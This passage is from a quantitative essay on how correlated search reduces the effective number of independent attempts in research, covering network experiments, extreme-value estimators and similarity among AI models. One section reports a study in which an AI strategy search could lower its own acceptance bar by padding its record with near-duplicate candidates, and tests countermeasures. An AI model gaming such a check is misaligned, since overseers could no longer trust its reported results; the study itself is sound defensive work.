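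The effective number of draws, N_e, doesn't measure this gain. By the tenth round, the researchers share everything except their latest attempt, and the correlation between their results is about 0.93. Under the common-factor model, ten draws with that correlation are equivalent to fewer than two independent draws. But N_e compares correlated draws with independent draws from the same distribution F, and here copying has greatly improved F. A low N_e alone therefore doesn't show that a field would do better if its members copied less.

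The gain from copying has experimental support. In Derex and Boyd's *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), people who worked in groups produced more complex artefacts than people who worked alone for the same amount of time.

The example assumes every line of work can improve forever. Suppose instead that each of the ten researchers starts on a different path, and that each path has a ceiling drawn independently from an exponential distribution with mean 30. Early progress does not predict the ceiling's height. Researchers who share results all move to whichever path leads after the first round and climb it at 2.93 per round. Those who work separately climb their own paths at 1 per round. The table gives the expected best result, assuming steady progress at these rates.

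| Rounds | Sharing one path | Ten separate paths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 25.7 | 20.0 |
| 30 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| 60 | 29.9 | 57.1 |
| No limit | 30.0 | 87.9 |

Sharing does better for about the first 28 rounds. After that, separation does better, mostly because it gives ten chances at a high ceiling instead of one. A comparison that stopped after 20 rounds would therefore favor sharing, while one that ran for 60 would favor separation.

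The result also depends on whether researchers can leave a path. If the group leaves each path after reaching its ceiling and starts on another, it explores all ten in about 102 rounds on average. It then also has the best of ten ceilings, so sharing slows the group but doesn't lower the final quality.

### Two studies with opposite results

Lazer and Friedman simulated a more complicated version of this problem in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) describes their agents as searching for good solutions on an NK landscape, a standard model of a complex problem. A solution has N components, and each component's contribution to its value depends on K others. If K is zero, agents can reach the best solution by improving one component at a time. As K rises, changing one component can make others contribute less,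 so the landscape becomes rugged, with many local peaks where every small change makes the solution worse.

Agents either explore on their own or copy a neighbour with a better solution. Good solutions spread faster in efficient networks, where information reaches everyone in a few steps. But less efficient networks reached higher average scores in the long run, because agents in efficient ones converged before they could explore much of the landscape.

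Five years later, Mason and Watts tested this idea on people and found the opposite. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), they ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 played Wildcat Wells, a game where players have 15 rounds to search a desert map for hidden oil. Players could see the results of their neighbours in one of eight networks. Efficient networks outperformed inefficient ones, even though Mason and Watts had designed the landscape to reward exploration. Sharing results also improved average success over independent search. They attributed the difference from the earlier simulations to assumptions about agents' behaviour that they thought did not hold for real people.

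*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) suggests another explanation. A player in Wildcat Wells can reach any point on the map in a single move, so a group that settles on a mediocre oil field can still find a better one by trying somewhere distant, like the group in the example above that can leave a path that has reached its ceiling. In technology, however, a distant improvement may be out of reach until somebody makes the inventions that lead to it.

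### When two lines of work have to meet

Derex and Boyd designed an experiment around that difference. They divided 144 students in Montpellier into 24 groups of six. Each student had 72 trials to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Two of the 56 initial combinations revealed a new ingredient, one A1 and the other B1. Students could then use A1 to discover A2 and A2 to discover A3, and a separate path led from B1 to B3. To get past the third level, a student needed both A3 and B3.

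In twelve groups, all six members saw one another's remedies after every trial. The other twelve groups were each divided into three pairs. For the first 36 trials, these students saw only their partner's work. Individual members then made short visits to other pairs.

| | Found A3 | Found B3 | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected groups | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Partly connected groups | 92% | 67% | 58% |

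Seven of the twelve partly connected groups found both third-level ingredients, and all seven combined them. None of the fully connected groups found both, although ten of the twelve reached the end of one path. If connectivity made no difference, all seven successes would fall in the same condition only about 0.5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation despite the small number of groups.

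The fully connected groups did better at first. When someone discovered a useful new ingredient, other players adopted it within two trials in almost 70% of cases. But once a group had refined remedies from one path, the early steps of the other path looked like wasted trials. These groups produced their best remedies after only 35 trials on average and then stopped improving.

Partial isolation doesn't guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to follow the same path, so they had nothing to combine when they met. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths but converged after the visits. Isolated groups need to try different things and make enough progress before contact to have something worth adding to the leading approach.

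The experiment is strong evidence that early sharing can prevent a later combination, but Derex and Boyd designed the task to require that combination. They also made learning easy, since a player could look up exactly how someone else had produced an ingredient. They note that outside the laboratory, small isolated groups may lose skills or invent things more slowly, and they expect some intermediate level of connection to work best.

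Studies of tasks closer to ordinary technical work found similar results. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions among networked groups of data scientists working on statistical modelling problems. Groups with inefficient communication networks consistently found better solutions. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) compared disclosure rules in a computational biology programming contest, where some entrants could see rivals' solutions while the contest was still running. Early disclosure steered entrants towards improving existing approaches, but it also reduced experimentation and narrowed the range of approaches they tried. It therefore had both effects from the simple example, faster climbing and fewer paths.

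### What decides between sharing and isolation

Ruggedness explains part of the disagreement. Mason, Jones and Goldstone varied it in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), where people guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' scores. Networks of local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less. Group members tended to converge on one solution even when another was equally good.

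The best network also depends on how people copy. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, compared ten networks and obtained both Lazer and Friedman's result and Mason and Watts's, depending on the rule for learning from others. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected networks do better if people follow the most common solution, and less connected ones do better if people copy the most successful member. A likely reason is that a new solution can't spread under the majority rule until several people have adopted it, so the group stays varied for longer even when everyone can see every solution.

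In the simulations of *How much to copy from others?* (2020), agents who copied part of a solution outperformed those who copied the whole. The parts they kept of their own solutions may have preserved some variety. Partial copying also produces combinations that neither agent had tried.

*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) extends this by giving agents different skills and letting them work on a problem together. Groups whose members only copy their better-performing neighbours often do worse than the same agents working independently. Well-connected networks do better than inefficient ones when agents mainly collaborate, but worse when they mainly copy. Communication therefore helps most when it combines different abilities, which is hard if everyone has the same training.

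Studies also reach different conclusions because some measure the average result and others measure the best one. According to *collective cognition*, a page on Lazer's research, people who influence one another while solving problems reach a higher average quality but a lower maximum than people who work independently. When users in a field adopt only the best result, the maximum matters, so a study that measures the average can make sharing look better than it is.

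When steps accumulate, copying can raise the maximum instead. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, a simulation from 2025, adding links always raised the highest level of development that the population reached. But the number of different inventions fell, and the average payoff was highest at an intermediate density of links. High levels in a cumulative model require many successive steps, and copying lets agents take those steps sooner. Derex and Boyd's task is cumulative too, but its highest levels require combining separate paths, which is probably why full connection failed there. The effect of copying on the maximum therefore depends both on whether steps accumulate and on whether later steps need something from a path that most people have abandoned.

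Several other models favour an intermediate amount of contact, but for different reasons. In *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024), people decide how much to experiment, knowing that they may learn from their neighbours' successes. The more neighbours they have, the less they experiment, so total information falls as the network becomes denser. Their welfare is still highest at an intermediate density, because a discovery helps only the person who made it if nobody else hears about it. This result doesn't require a rugged landscape, since the harm from too much contact can come from people relying on others to experiment.

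Isolation keeps a search varied, but it also withholds useful results. Nakajima's coordinator avoids this problem by sharing every clue and then sending people to different boxes. In cumulative research, a funder might do something similar by requiring researchers to publish all results while paying some of them to continue on a path that looks worse. But those researchers would know that they were behind. The pairs in Derex and Boyd's experiment kept to their own paths for the first 36 trials partly because they couldn't see that anyone else was doing better. The funder would therefore have to make staying worthwhile despite the usual incentives to join the leaders.

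## How is the effective number measured among people and AI models?

So far we have mostly assumed a correlation and worked out its effect on the best draw. For a real field, we have to estimate the effective number of independent draws from records of what people or AI systems produced. Most such records show how similar ordinary results are, but discovery depends on how similar the best results are. A case from genetics shows that these two kinds of similarity can give very different effective numbers.

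### Two counts from the same genomes

A genome-wide association study looks for links between a disease and hundreds of thousands of SNPs, positions where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter. Each test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce an association at least as strong. Researchers follow up the smallest p-values, so the smallest one corresponds to the best draw. People tend to inherit neighbouring SNPs together, so their tests are correlated.

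Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, estimated how many independent tests are equivalent to testing 359,491 SNPs. They randomly labelled half of 2,989 genotyped British volunteers as "cases", tested every SNP and recorded the smallest p-values. Since the labels were random, every association was due to chance. They did this 10,000 times. In 5% of the repetitions, the smallest p-value was below about 2.2 × 10^(−7), as would be expected from 227,838 independent tests. So 227,838 is N_e under the definition that matches probabilities at a given level.

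A shortcut formula that uses only the correlations between SNPs, and not the smallest p-value, gave an effective number of 33,279, almost seven times too low. The formula had worked well for detecting population structure, which depends on the overall pattern of genotypes rather than on the most extreme test.

The repetitions also let them check whether a single N_e describes the data. If it does, the smallest p-value follows a Beta distribution whose first parameter is 1. They estimated this parameter at 0.97 in the combined sample. The difference from 1 was statistically significant but small, so a single N_e was a good approximation for these data. The fit was much worse in their earlier work on another set of markers.

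Dudbridge and Gusnanto also repeated the calculation on random subsets of the SNPs to see how N_e grows as markers are added. They estimated that it would level off at about 693,000 for the whole genome. One could study a research field the same way, by drawing random subsets of its researchers and seeing how quickly the best result improves as the subsets get larger.

However, geneticists can generate 10,000 alternative datasets by relabeling their volunteers 10,000 times. A scientific field has only one history, so we need estimators that can work from a single history.

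### The same laboratories on many problems

One option is to find many occasions on which the same researchers could have produced a best result. Smith estimates the extremal coefficient this way, using the annual maximum rainfall at pairs of sites. In research, the sites could be laboratories, and the years could be separate problems that every laboratory worked on.

The method starts by fitting an extreme value distribution to each site's maxima. It then converts the maxima to a common scale on which each has the distribution F(y) = e^(−1/y). This removes differences in how wet the sites are, or in how skilled the laboratories are. On the new scale, the reciprocal 1/Y has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a small reciprocal marks an exceptional year. If two sites have extremal coefficient N_e, the smaller of their two reciprocals has mean 1/N_e. With N years of data, the estimate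 is therefore

N_e = N / (sum over the years of the smaller reciprocal).

Suppose one laboratory's reciprocals over five years are 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 1.3 and 2.0, and another's are 0.3, 0.4, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.8. The smaller reciprocals in each year are 0.2, 0.4, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.8, which add up to 4.3. The estimate is 5/4.3, so the two laboratories are worth about 1.16 independent ones. With more laboratories, we would take the smallest reciprocal each year.

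The estimate is imprecise when there are few occasions. If we knew the distributions used in the conversion exactly, the estimate's standard error with N occasions would be about 1/√N of its value, or 14% with 50 years and 45% with five. In practice the conversion also affects the error, so Smith repeats the whole calculation with each year left out in turn to see how much the estimate changes.

This method rightly uses best results, but it gives the poorest years the most weight. In the example, the worst year contributes 1.8 of the 4.3. The weighting does no harm if N_e is the same at every level. But if the draws are normal, the method will mostly measure how correlated the laboratories are in their bad years, and so understate how many separate chances they have at a breakthrough.

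### Clusters in a single record

We can estimate the extremal index θ, the factor by which dependence over time shrinks the effective number of draws, even from a single sequence of attempts. For all the usual estimators, we first choose a high threshold and note which attempts exceed it. The estimators differ in how they group these attempts.

Suppose a field makes 200 attempts, and attempts 12, 13, 15, 58, 59, 61, 62, 130, 171 and 172 succeed. By eye, these ten successes form four clusters, so θ would be 4/10.

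The blocks estimator cuts the record into equal blocks and divides the number of blocks with at least one success by the total number of successes, as Buriticá and colleagues describe it. With blocks of 25 attempts, the estimate is 0.40. With blocks of 20, a boundary between attempts 60 and 61 splits a cluster, so the estimate rises to 0.50.

Robert, Segers and Ferro (2009), in *A sliding blocks estimator for the extremal index*, instead estimate θ from the share of blocks without any success. In theory, this share should be about e^(−θτ), where τ is the average number of successes per block, so they divide minus its logarithm by τ. They also slide the block along the record one attempt at a time, which gives 181 overlapping blocks of 20 attempts instead of ten separate ones. These blocks are strongly dependent, but Robert and colleagues prove that using them makes the estimate more precise.

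The runs estimator starts a new cluster whenever two successes are separated by at least a set number of consecutive failures, which the analyst has to choose.

Ferro and Segers (2003), in *Inference for clusters of extreme values*, found a way to estimate θ before identifying any clusters. It uses the gaps between successive exceedances, measured as multiples of the average gap. As *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) explains, the method relies on the pattern of waiting times described earlier: a gap is close to zero with probability 1 − θ and otherwise exponential with mean 1/θ. The average gap is then 1, and the average squared gap is θ · 2/θ², or 2/θ. Therefore

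θ = 2 · (average gap)² / (average squared gap).

The code in *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) includes a small correction, replacing the gaps T with T − 1 in the numerator and their squares with (T − 1)(T − 2) in the denominator.

The table gives the estimates for the example, all computed from the same ten successes.

| Method | Choice the analyst makes | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|
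| Blocks | blocks of 20 or 25 attempts | 0.50 or 0.40 |
| Share of separate blocks without a success | blocks of 20 or 25 attempts | 0.69 or 0.55 |
| Share of sliding blocks without a success | blocks of 20 or 25 attempts | 0.58 or 0.62 |
| Runs | new cluster after 1, 3 or 50 failures | 0.60, 0.40 or 0.20 |
| Intervals (Ferro and Segers) | none beyond the bar itself | 0.66 |

Depending on the method, 200 attempts count as anywhere from 40 to 138 independent ones. The intervals estimator avoids one arbitrary choice, but a short record still limits its accuracy. Ferro and Segers also use their estimate to identify clusters, by treating the longest gaps as the ones between clusters. Here this gives six clusters, two more than most people would see.

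We can use the formulas of Robert and colleagues to work out how long a record would need to be. Suppose θ is 0.25, cluster sizes follow a geometric distribution, and each block contains one cluster on average. With 20 clusters, the sliding estimator has a standard error of about 24% of θ. Reducing that to 10% would take about 120 clusters, or 480 exceptional results, which is more than most fields have produced.

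Raising the bar gets closer to the level we care about but leaves fewer gaps to estimate from, as *Threshold selection for extremal index estimation* (2020) points out, while lowering it would add more ordinary exceedances. When a field grows, successes come closer together simply because there are more researchers, and an estimator that assumes a stationary sequence will wrongly count this as clustering. None of these estimators can detect an assumption that everyone shared for the whole period.

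### Counts from a correlation matrix

Measuring how correlated results are in general is much easier. Geneticists and financial researchers often put the pairwise correlations in a matrix and use its eigenvalues to calculate an effective number. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the total variation lies along one of a set of uncorrelated directions. All n eigenvalues equal 1 if the n draws are uncorrelated, while one eigenvalue equals n and the rest are zero if the draws are all copies of one draw.

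Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, describe four formulas that geneticists use:

- Nyholt's is 1 + (n−1)(1 − V/n), where V is the variance of the eigenvalues.
- Li and Ji's adds one for each eigenvalue of at least 1, plus the fractional part of every eigenvalue.
- Gao's is the number of eigenvalues, starting with the largest, needed to cover more than 99.5% of the total.
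- Galwey's is the square of the sum of their square roots, divided by their sum.

All four give 1 when the draws are identical and, with rare exceptions for Gao's, n when they are uncorrelated. They disagree in between. The table compares their computed values for two sets of a hundred draws. In one, every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The other contains ten independent ideas, one of which appears 91 times.

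| Method | Every pair correlated at 0.5 | Ten ideas, one repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Kish's formula | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Count used by Nikolopoulos | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Li and Ji | 51 | 10 |
| Galwey | 59 | 3.4 |
| Nyholt | 75 | 18 |
| Gao | 100 | 10 |
| Actual N_e, matching the expected best (normal draws) | 16 | 10 |

In the second set, the copies can't change the best result, so N_e is exactly 10 at every level. Li and Ji's formula and Gao's both give 10 here, but their values for the first set are far from 16. The genetic formulas' high values for the first set may be reasonable for their usual purpose, since a genetic association has to pass a very strict threshold, and N_e for correlated normal draws is larger at high levels. But none of the formulas takes a level as an input, so we can't expect any of them to be right at every level.

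### Five hundred strategies with no real value

When many trading strategies are tested on past data, how good the best one looks depends partly on how many independent chances there were to score well by luck. Nikolopoulos simulated this with 500 strategies that had no predictive value and ran each scenario a thousand times. Each strategy's score was a test statistic in standard deviations, and the winner was the strategy whose score was furthest from zero.

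In one set of scenarios, the strategies fell into groups whose members were practically identical. The effective count then ran from 1 when all 500 were the same to 500 when they were independent, and it predicted the winner's score well:

| Groups of strategies | Effective count | Winner's average score | Score predicted from the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 1.90 | 1.95 |
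| 100 | 106.7 | 2.78 | 2.81 |
| 500 (all independent) | 500 | 3.26 | 3.27 |

A prediction that ignored correlation would have been 3.27 in every row. The prediction from the effective count was within 4% of the simulated score in all these scenarios.

But the same count fails when members of a group are less alike. With one group and a correlation of 0.6, the count fell to 2.8, which predicts a winning score of 1.34. The actual average was 2.56, about what the best of 50 independent strategies achieved in the same simulations. With ten groups, the count was 27, but the winner did as well as the best of roughly 250 independent strategies. Even with 25 groups, the winning score was 19% above the prediction, so the simulations don't support Nikolopoulos's claim that the count is robust and fails only when there is approximately a single noisy group.

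The count works for near-copies because picking the best of a group of copies gains nothing. When the members differ, picking the best can gain a lot, and the count mostly doesn't reflect this. Real searches can have the same problem. When Nikolopoulos tuned a common machine-learning method in 400 ways on random data, the count was 2.9, yet the best of the 400 again did about as well as the best of 50 independent attempts.

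The effective number also depends on which quantity we correlate. In another simulation, a thousand sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.9 and an effective number of 1.24. Turning the forecasts into trades, and trading only on strong signals, raised the effective number to 3.3 and the winner's average score from 1.8 to 2.6. Researchers with very similar beliefs may likewise get less similar results if small differences in belief determine which experiments they run.

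### A language model searching for strategies

Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, applied such counts to AI systems. In each search, a language model proposed a trading strategy, tested it on past data, received criticism and proposed another, usually until it had tried about a hundred. The 53 searches used either GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. Gençay then measured how correlated the returns of the strategies in each search were.

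A hundred candidates were worth 6 to 8 independent ones by an eigenvalue count and 10 to 32 by Kish's formula. They contained 22 to 44 distinct hypotheses. All three measures describe ordinary candidates, so none of them is N_e for the best one. The eigenvalue count is probably too low, given how much such a count understated the winner in the simulations above, although it works best when near-copies are common, as they were in these searches.

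GPT-4.1 repeated itself more often than Claude Sonnet 5. In the searches without any special acceptance rule, 62% of GPT-4.1's candidates had returns with a correlation of at least 0.95 with an earlier candidate, compared with 43% of Claude's. GPT-4.1 also tried fewer distinct hypotheses, 25 to Claude's 44. Yet Kish's formula gave nearly the same effective number for both, 22.6 and 23.4. The formula depends only on the average correlation, which works out to about 0.03 in both cases, and that average can be low even when many candidates are near-copies.

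Applying the counts from finance and genetics to discovery raises a further problem. Both fields use them to find out how many chances there were of getting a false result by luck. The strategies in the simulation had no value, and none of Gençay's searches found a strategy with a clear profit on new data. The correlation between lucky errors may differ from the correlation between the true qualities of research results.

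### Moving the count with near-duplicates

An effective count becomes less reliable if the searcher can influence it and benefits from doing so. Gençay studied a search that accepts a strategy only if its score exceeds what luck would be expected to produce. This acceptance bar is

bar = (standard deviation of the scores so far) × K(N),

where K(N) is approximately the expected best of N independent normal draws. Testing another mediocre strategy raises K(N) slightly, but it also makes the scores less spread out, and the second effect is larger. After a hundred trials, one more with an average score lowers the bar by about 0.4%. A search can therefore make its favourite strategy acceptable by adding mediocre variations.

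To test this, Gençay inserted 30 near-duplicates with average scores into each of twelve records of earlier searches. The bar fell by a median of 0.18 on the Sharpe ratio (a strategy's return divided by its volatility). A minimum standard deviation reduced the fall to 0.05, and a rule that the bar could never go down prevented it.

Gençay argues that replacing N with an effective count would make this problem worse. Near-duplicates raise the average correlation, which lowers the effective count and, with it, both parts of the bar. The study didn't test this, but the table of formulas shows how it could happen. Adding ninety copies of one of ten ideas reduces the count from 10 to 1.2 under Kish's formula, even though the best of the ten is as good as before. Gençay therefore uses the actual number of trials during the search and calculates the effective number only afterwards.

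It is less clear whether language models would exploit this without being told to. GPT-4.1's median rate of near-duplicates was 69% when it could see a bar that could fall, and 65% when it couldn't see the bar. Each condition had three runs, so this is very weak evidence.

A research funder could face the same problem. If it rewarded fields for a high measured diversity of projects, researchers could describe similar projects in different words. They would also benefit from submitting many variations of one project if the funder relaxed its standards of evidence when the effective count was low.

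### Counting repeated ideas

When results have no scores to correlate, we can count how often people come up with the same idea. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, when they mark the animals they catch and count how many they catch again. If there are K equally likely ideas, two people have the same one with probability 1/K, so we can estimate K by dividing the number of pairs of people by the number of pairs whose ideas match. Two hundred people form 19,900 pairs, so 20 matching pairs would suggest about a thousand possible ideas.

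This estimate is too low if some ideas are more popular than others, because popular ideas produce most of the matches. The estimate also depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same.

In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation* (2011), Kornish and Ulrich studied five data sets containing 1,368 ideas, an average of 274 each, from people who had worked without seeing one another's ideas. They found little repetition. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar people, they estimated about a thousand distinct ideas for the narrowest topic and more than two thousand for the broader ones. If there were a thousand equally likely ideas, 274 submissions would contain about 240 different ones, a thousand submissions about 630, and ten thousand nearly all of them.

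These numbers suggest that moderately large groups of people waste little effort on exact repeats. But Kornish and Ulrich also found that ideas resembling many others tended to be more valuable. If people repeat the best ideas most often, the effective number for discovery is lower than the overall rate of repetition suggests.

Language models seem to repeat themselves much sooner than people. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. After they removed near-duplicates, about 200 remained per topic. If those 200 had been equally likely, the first thousand attempts would have found almost all of them. The comparison with people is rough, because the two studies covered different topics and identified repeats in different ways. The ideas also came from a single 2024 model prompted many times,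 whereas Kornish and Ulrich's came from many people.

An idea becomes a draw only when somebody tries it, since its quality depends on what happens then. In a 2025 follow-up by the same group, researchers carried out both human and AI-generated ideas, and the scores of the AI-generated ones fell more. The number of distinct ideas can be lower than N_e, because two laboratories can try the same idea and get different results, or higher, because two different ideas can fail due to the same false assumption.

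### How alike are different AI models?

Using several models instead of one should help only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

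We can translate this into the copying model with a common clue. If two wrong models share an answer with probability c and otherwise choose at random, they agree with probability c + (1−c)/3, which is 60% when c is 0.4. This translation is rough because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and independent people would also choose them.

Similar patterns appear when there is no right answer. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots and examined the answers of more than 70 models. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models often gave strikingly similar answers. When 25 models were each asked 50 times to write a metaphor about time, most of the answers described time as a river or a weaver.

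Both studies measure correlation in ordinary results. They make it unlikely that ten models are equivalent to ten independent researchers, but they don't establish the effective number. Models that give the same typical answer might still differ in their rare good ones, as correlated normal draws do. Or their best answers might all depend on the same training data, and N_e would then stay low at every level.

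AI tools may also make human researchers more alike. Hao and colleagues analyzed 41.3 million papers and reported in *Nature* in 2026 that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while AI adoption narrowed the range of topics studied by 4.6%. Scientists choose whether to use AI, so AI may not have caused all of the difference between users and non-users. The narrowing is small compared with a tripling of output, so these results don't show that the effective number of draws has fallen. The study also measured which topics scientists work on, not whether their best results coincide.

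We could measure N_e much more directly for AI models, because we can run the same models on many problems. Suppose ten models each solve 5% of a large set of hard problems. If their successes were independent, together they would solve about 40% of the set. If they solve only 15%, N_e is ln 0.85 / ln 0.95, or about 3.2. Part of the gap between 15% and 40% would exist because some problems are too hard for all of the models, so adding a different but equally capable model might not close it. The problems would also have to be hard enough that most attempts fail, because N_e could be very different on routine problems.

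## Does correlated search leave larger improvements undiscovered?

Suppose that 1,000 researchers are equivalent to 100 independent ones. Their best result is then only as good as 100 independent attempts would have produced, so a fresh searcher, whose draws are independent of the field's, should have a better chance of beating it than the size of the field suggests. But fresh searchers might make improvements more often without making larger ones.

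To tell these apart, we need four quantities: the shortfall, or how far the field's best lies below the best of a thousand independent draws; the chance that a fresh searcher sets a record; the average size of that record; and the gain from a batch of fresh searchers. The calculations are simplest if N_e is the same at every level. *Limiting Behavior of Maxima under Dependence* (Herrmann, Hofert and Nešlehová, 2024) calls this property a power diagonal. With it, the limiting distribution of the best draw stays within the three classical families, whereas under dependence in general it can be any continuous distribution.

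### The shortfall on a common scale

We can compare the tails by measuring how rare each result is. Let H(x) = −ln(1 − F(x)), so a single draw exceeds x with probability e^(−H). A one-in-a-hundred result has H = 4.6, and a one-in-a-thousand result has H = 6.9. On this scale every continuous distribution becomes exponential with mean 1, so the best of N_e independent draws averages about ln N_e + 0.577. Correlation therefore lowers the average H of the field's best result by about ln(n/N_e), whatever the tail. In the example, this is ln 10 = 2.3.

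The tail determines how much quality those 2.3 units represent:

- With an exponential tail, quality is βH, so the shortfall is 2.3β.
- With a Pareto tail, quality grows as e^(H/a), so correlation divides the best result by 10^(1/a). This is 3.2 for a = 2 and 1.26 for a = 10.
- With a normal tail, quality rises ever more slowly with H. The expected best falls from 3.24 standard deviations to 2.51, a shortfall of 0.73.

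### More records, but not always larger ones

The chance that a fresh draw beats the field's best is the probability of exceeding x, averaged over where that best might lie:

∫ (1 − F(x)) d(F(x)^N_e) = 1 − N_e/(N_e + 1) = 1/(N_e + 1).

This is the 1/(n + 1) rule with N_e in place of n. In the example, the chance is 1 in 101 instead of 1 in 1,001, so fresh searchers set records about ten times as often as the independent model predicts.

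*Limit theorems for record indicators in threshold F^α-schemes* (He and Borovkov, 2019) extends Nevzorov's more general version of this rule. In Nevzorov's version, each draw has its own weight α and the distribution F^α, and the latest draw sets a record with probability α divided by the sum of all weights so far, including its own. A correlated field can enter as a single draw with weight N_e, which need not be a whole number, and a fresh searcher as another with weight 1. In this model, the height of a new best is independent of who set it, so the fresh searcher is no more likely to hold the record when it is high than when it is low.

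We can also use the H scale to find the average size of a record. On this scale, successive records are separated by independent exponential steps with mean 1, a fact used in *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026). The steps don't depend on the height of the old record, which *Records in stochastic processes* (2012), a review of record statistics, attributes to the exponential distribution's lack of memory. We then only have to convert one unit of H back into quality.

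For an exponential tail, one unit of H is always worth β, so records over a correlated field are no larger on average than records over an independent one. For the other tails we need the mean excess, the average amount by which draws above a level u exceed it. Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, give it for the generalised Pareto distribution, a family that covers exponential tails, Pareto tails and tails with a hard ceiling:

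mean excess at u = β/(1 − ξ) + ξu/(1 − ξ).

Here β is the scale and ξ is the shape. For exponential tails, ξ = 0 and the formula reduces to β. For Pareto tails, ξ = 1/a, and if the lowest value is 1, the formula reduces to x/(a − 1), where x is the best result so far. The average improvement is therefore 11% of the old record for a = 10 and 100% for a = 2. Correlation makes this improvement smaller in absolute terms because it lowers the old record. With a = 2, a new record adds 17.7 on average if the old one was 17.7, and 56.1 if it was 56.1.

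If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Ghosh and Resnick show that a plot of average excesses from data then converges to a random curve. In such a field, past improvements would not reliably indicate the average size of the next one.

With normal tails, by contrast, a lower best leaves room for larger improvements. *Consistency bands for the mean excess function* (2015) notes that the mean excess of light-tailed distributions falls towards zero as the level rises. For a hundred researchers with ρ = 0.5, the expected best is 1.77 standard deviations, and a fresh draw that beats that level does so by 0.40 on average. For a hundred independent researchers, the expected best is 2.51 and the average excess is 0.32.

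The expected gain from one fresh searcher is the chance of a record times its average size. When a thousand researchers are equivalent to 100 independent ones, this gain is ten times what the independent model predicts if the tail is exponential, about twelve times if it is normal, and only 3.2 times if it is Pareto with a = 2. Correlation raises the gain by a smaller factor when the tail is heavier, even though the field loses more from correlation in that case.

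### A thousand newcomers

A batch of fresh searchers can set several records in succession. If a thousand of them join a field worth 100, the expected number of records they set is

1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/1,100 ≈ ln 11 = 2.4.

With an exponential tail, each record adds β on average, so the batch adds β ln 11 = 2.4β. If the original thousand had been independent, the same batch would have added only β ln 2 = 0.69β. The batch recovers slightly more than the shortfall because it is equivalent to a thousand independent draws.

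Suppose instead that the newcomers are independent of the old field but so similar to one another that they too count as only 100 independent draws. Together the two groups count as 200, and the gain falls back to β ln 2. The table gives the results for all the tails, computed with constant effective numbers.

| | Old field worth 1,000, newcomers worth 1,000 | Old field worth 100, newcomers worth 1,000 | Old field worth 100, newcomers worth 100 |
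|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that newcomers take the lead | 50% | 91% | 50% |
| Exponential: gain | 0.69β | 2.4β | 0.69β |
| Pareto, a = 10: best multiplied by | 1.07 | 1.27 | 1.07 |
| Pareto, a = 2: best multiplied by | 1.41 | 3.3 | 1.41 |
| Normal: gain in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

A heavy tail makes a large batch more valuable. Ozdenoren and Erkurt model independent contestants and find that two are best when each can make unlimited draws, but that heavy tails favour more contestants when draws are limited. They mention Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that funded several COVID-19 vaccine candidates in parallel. Candidates that share a mechanism can all fail together, so they would be worth fewer independent draws than there are candidates.

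Hiring another thousand people from the same field would usually add much less than hiring a thousand from an unrelated one. In the logistic model, where n researchers count as n^α independent draws, a thousand researchers count as exactly 100 if α = 2/3. Doubling the field to 2,000 raises that to 159, a gain of 0.46β if the tail is exponential. In a more extreme example from Herrmann and colleagues, each additional draw adds a constant fraction less to N_e than the one before. If that fraction is 1%, a thousand researchers count as almost exactly 100 independent draws, and no number of further recruits could raise the total above 100.

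These fields have the same N_e today, so their current results could look alike even though expansion would help only one of them. To distinguish them, we would have to know how N_e changed as each field grew.

A batch of newcomers can be useful even if they are only partly independent of one another. If they herd as in the logistic model but work in ten isolated groups of a hundred, each group is worth 21.5 independent draws and the ten together are worth 215. With an exponential tail, the gain is then 1.15β, about a quarter of the way from the 0.69β of one large herd to the 2.4β of a thousand independent searchers.

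### When a whole field is unlucky

A constant N_e is misleading for a field with one common factor. The shared part S moves everyone's results together, so some fields have almost no shortfall and others have a large one. The table, computed by numerical integration, shows this for a hundred researchers with normal draws and ρ = 0.5.

| Shared part S | Expected best of the field | Shortfall | Chance that a fresh draw beats it |
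|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 1.07 | 1.44 | 15% |
| Average | 1.77 | 0.73 | 4.4% |
| One standard deviation above average | 2.48 | 0.03 | 0.9% |
| Averaged over all S | 1.77 | 0.73 | 8.0% |

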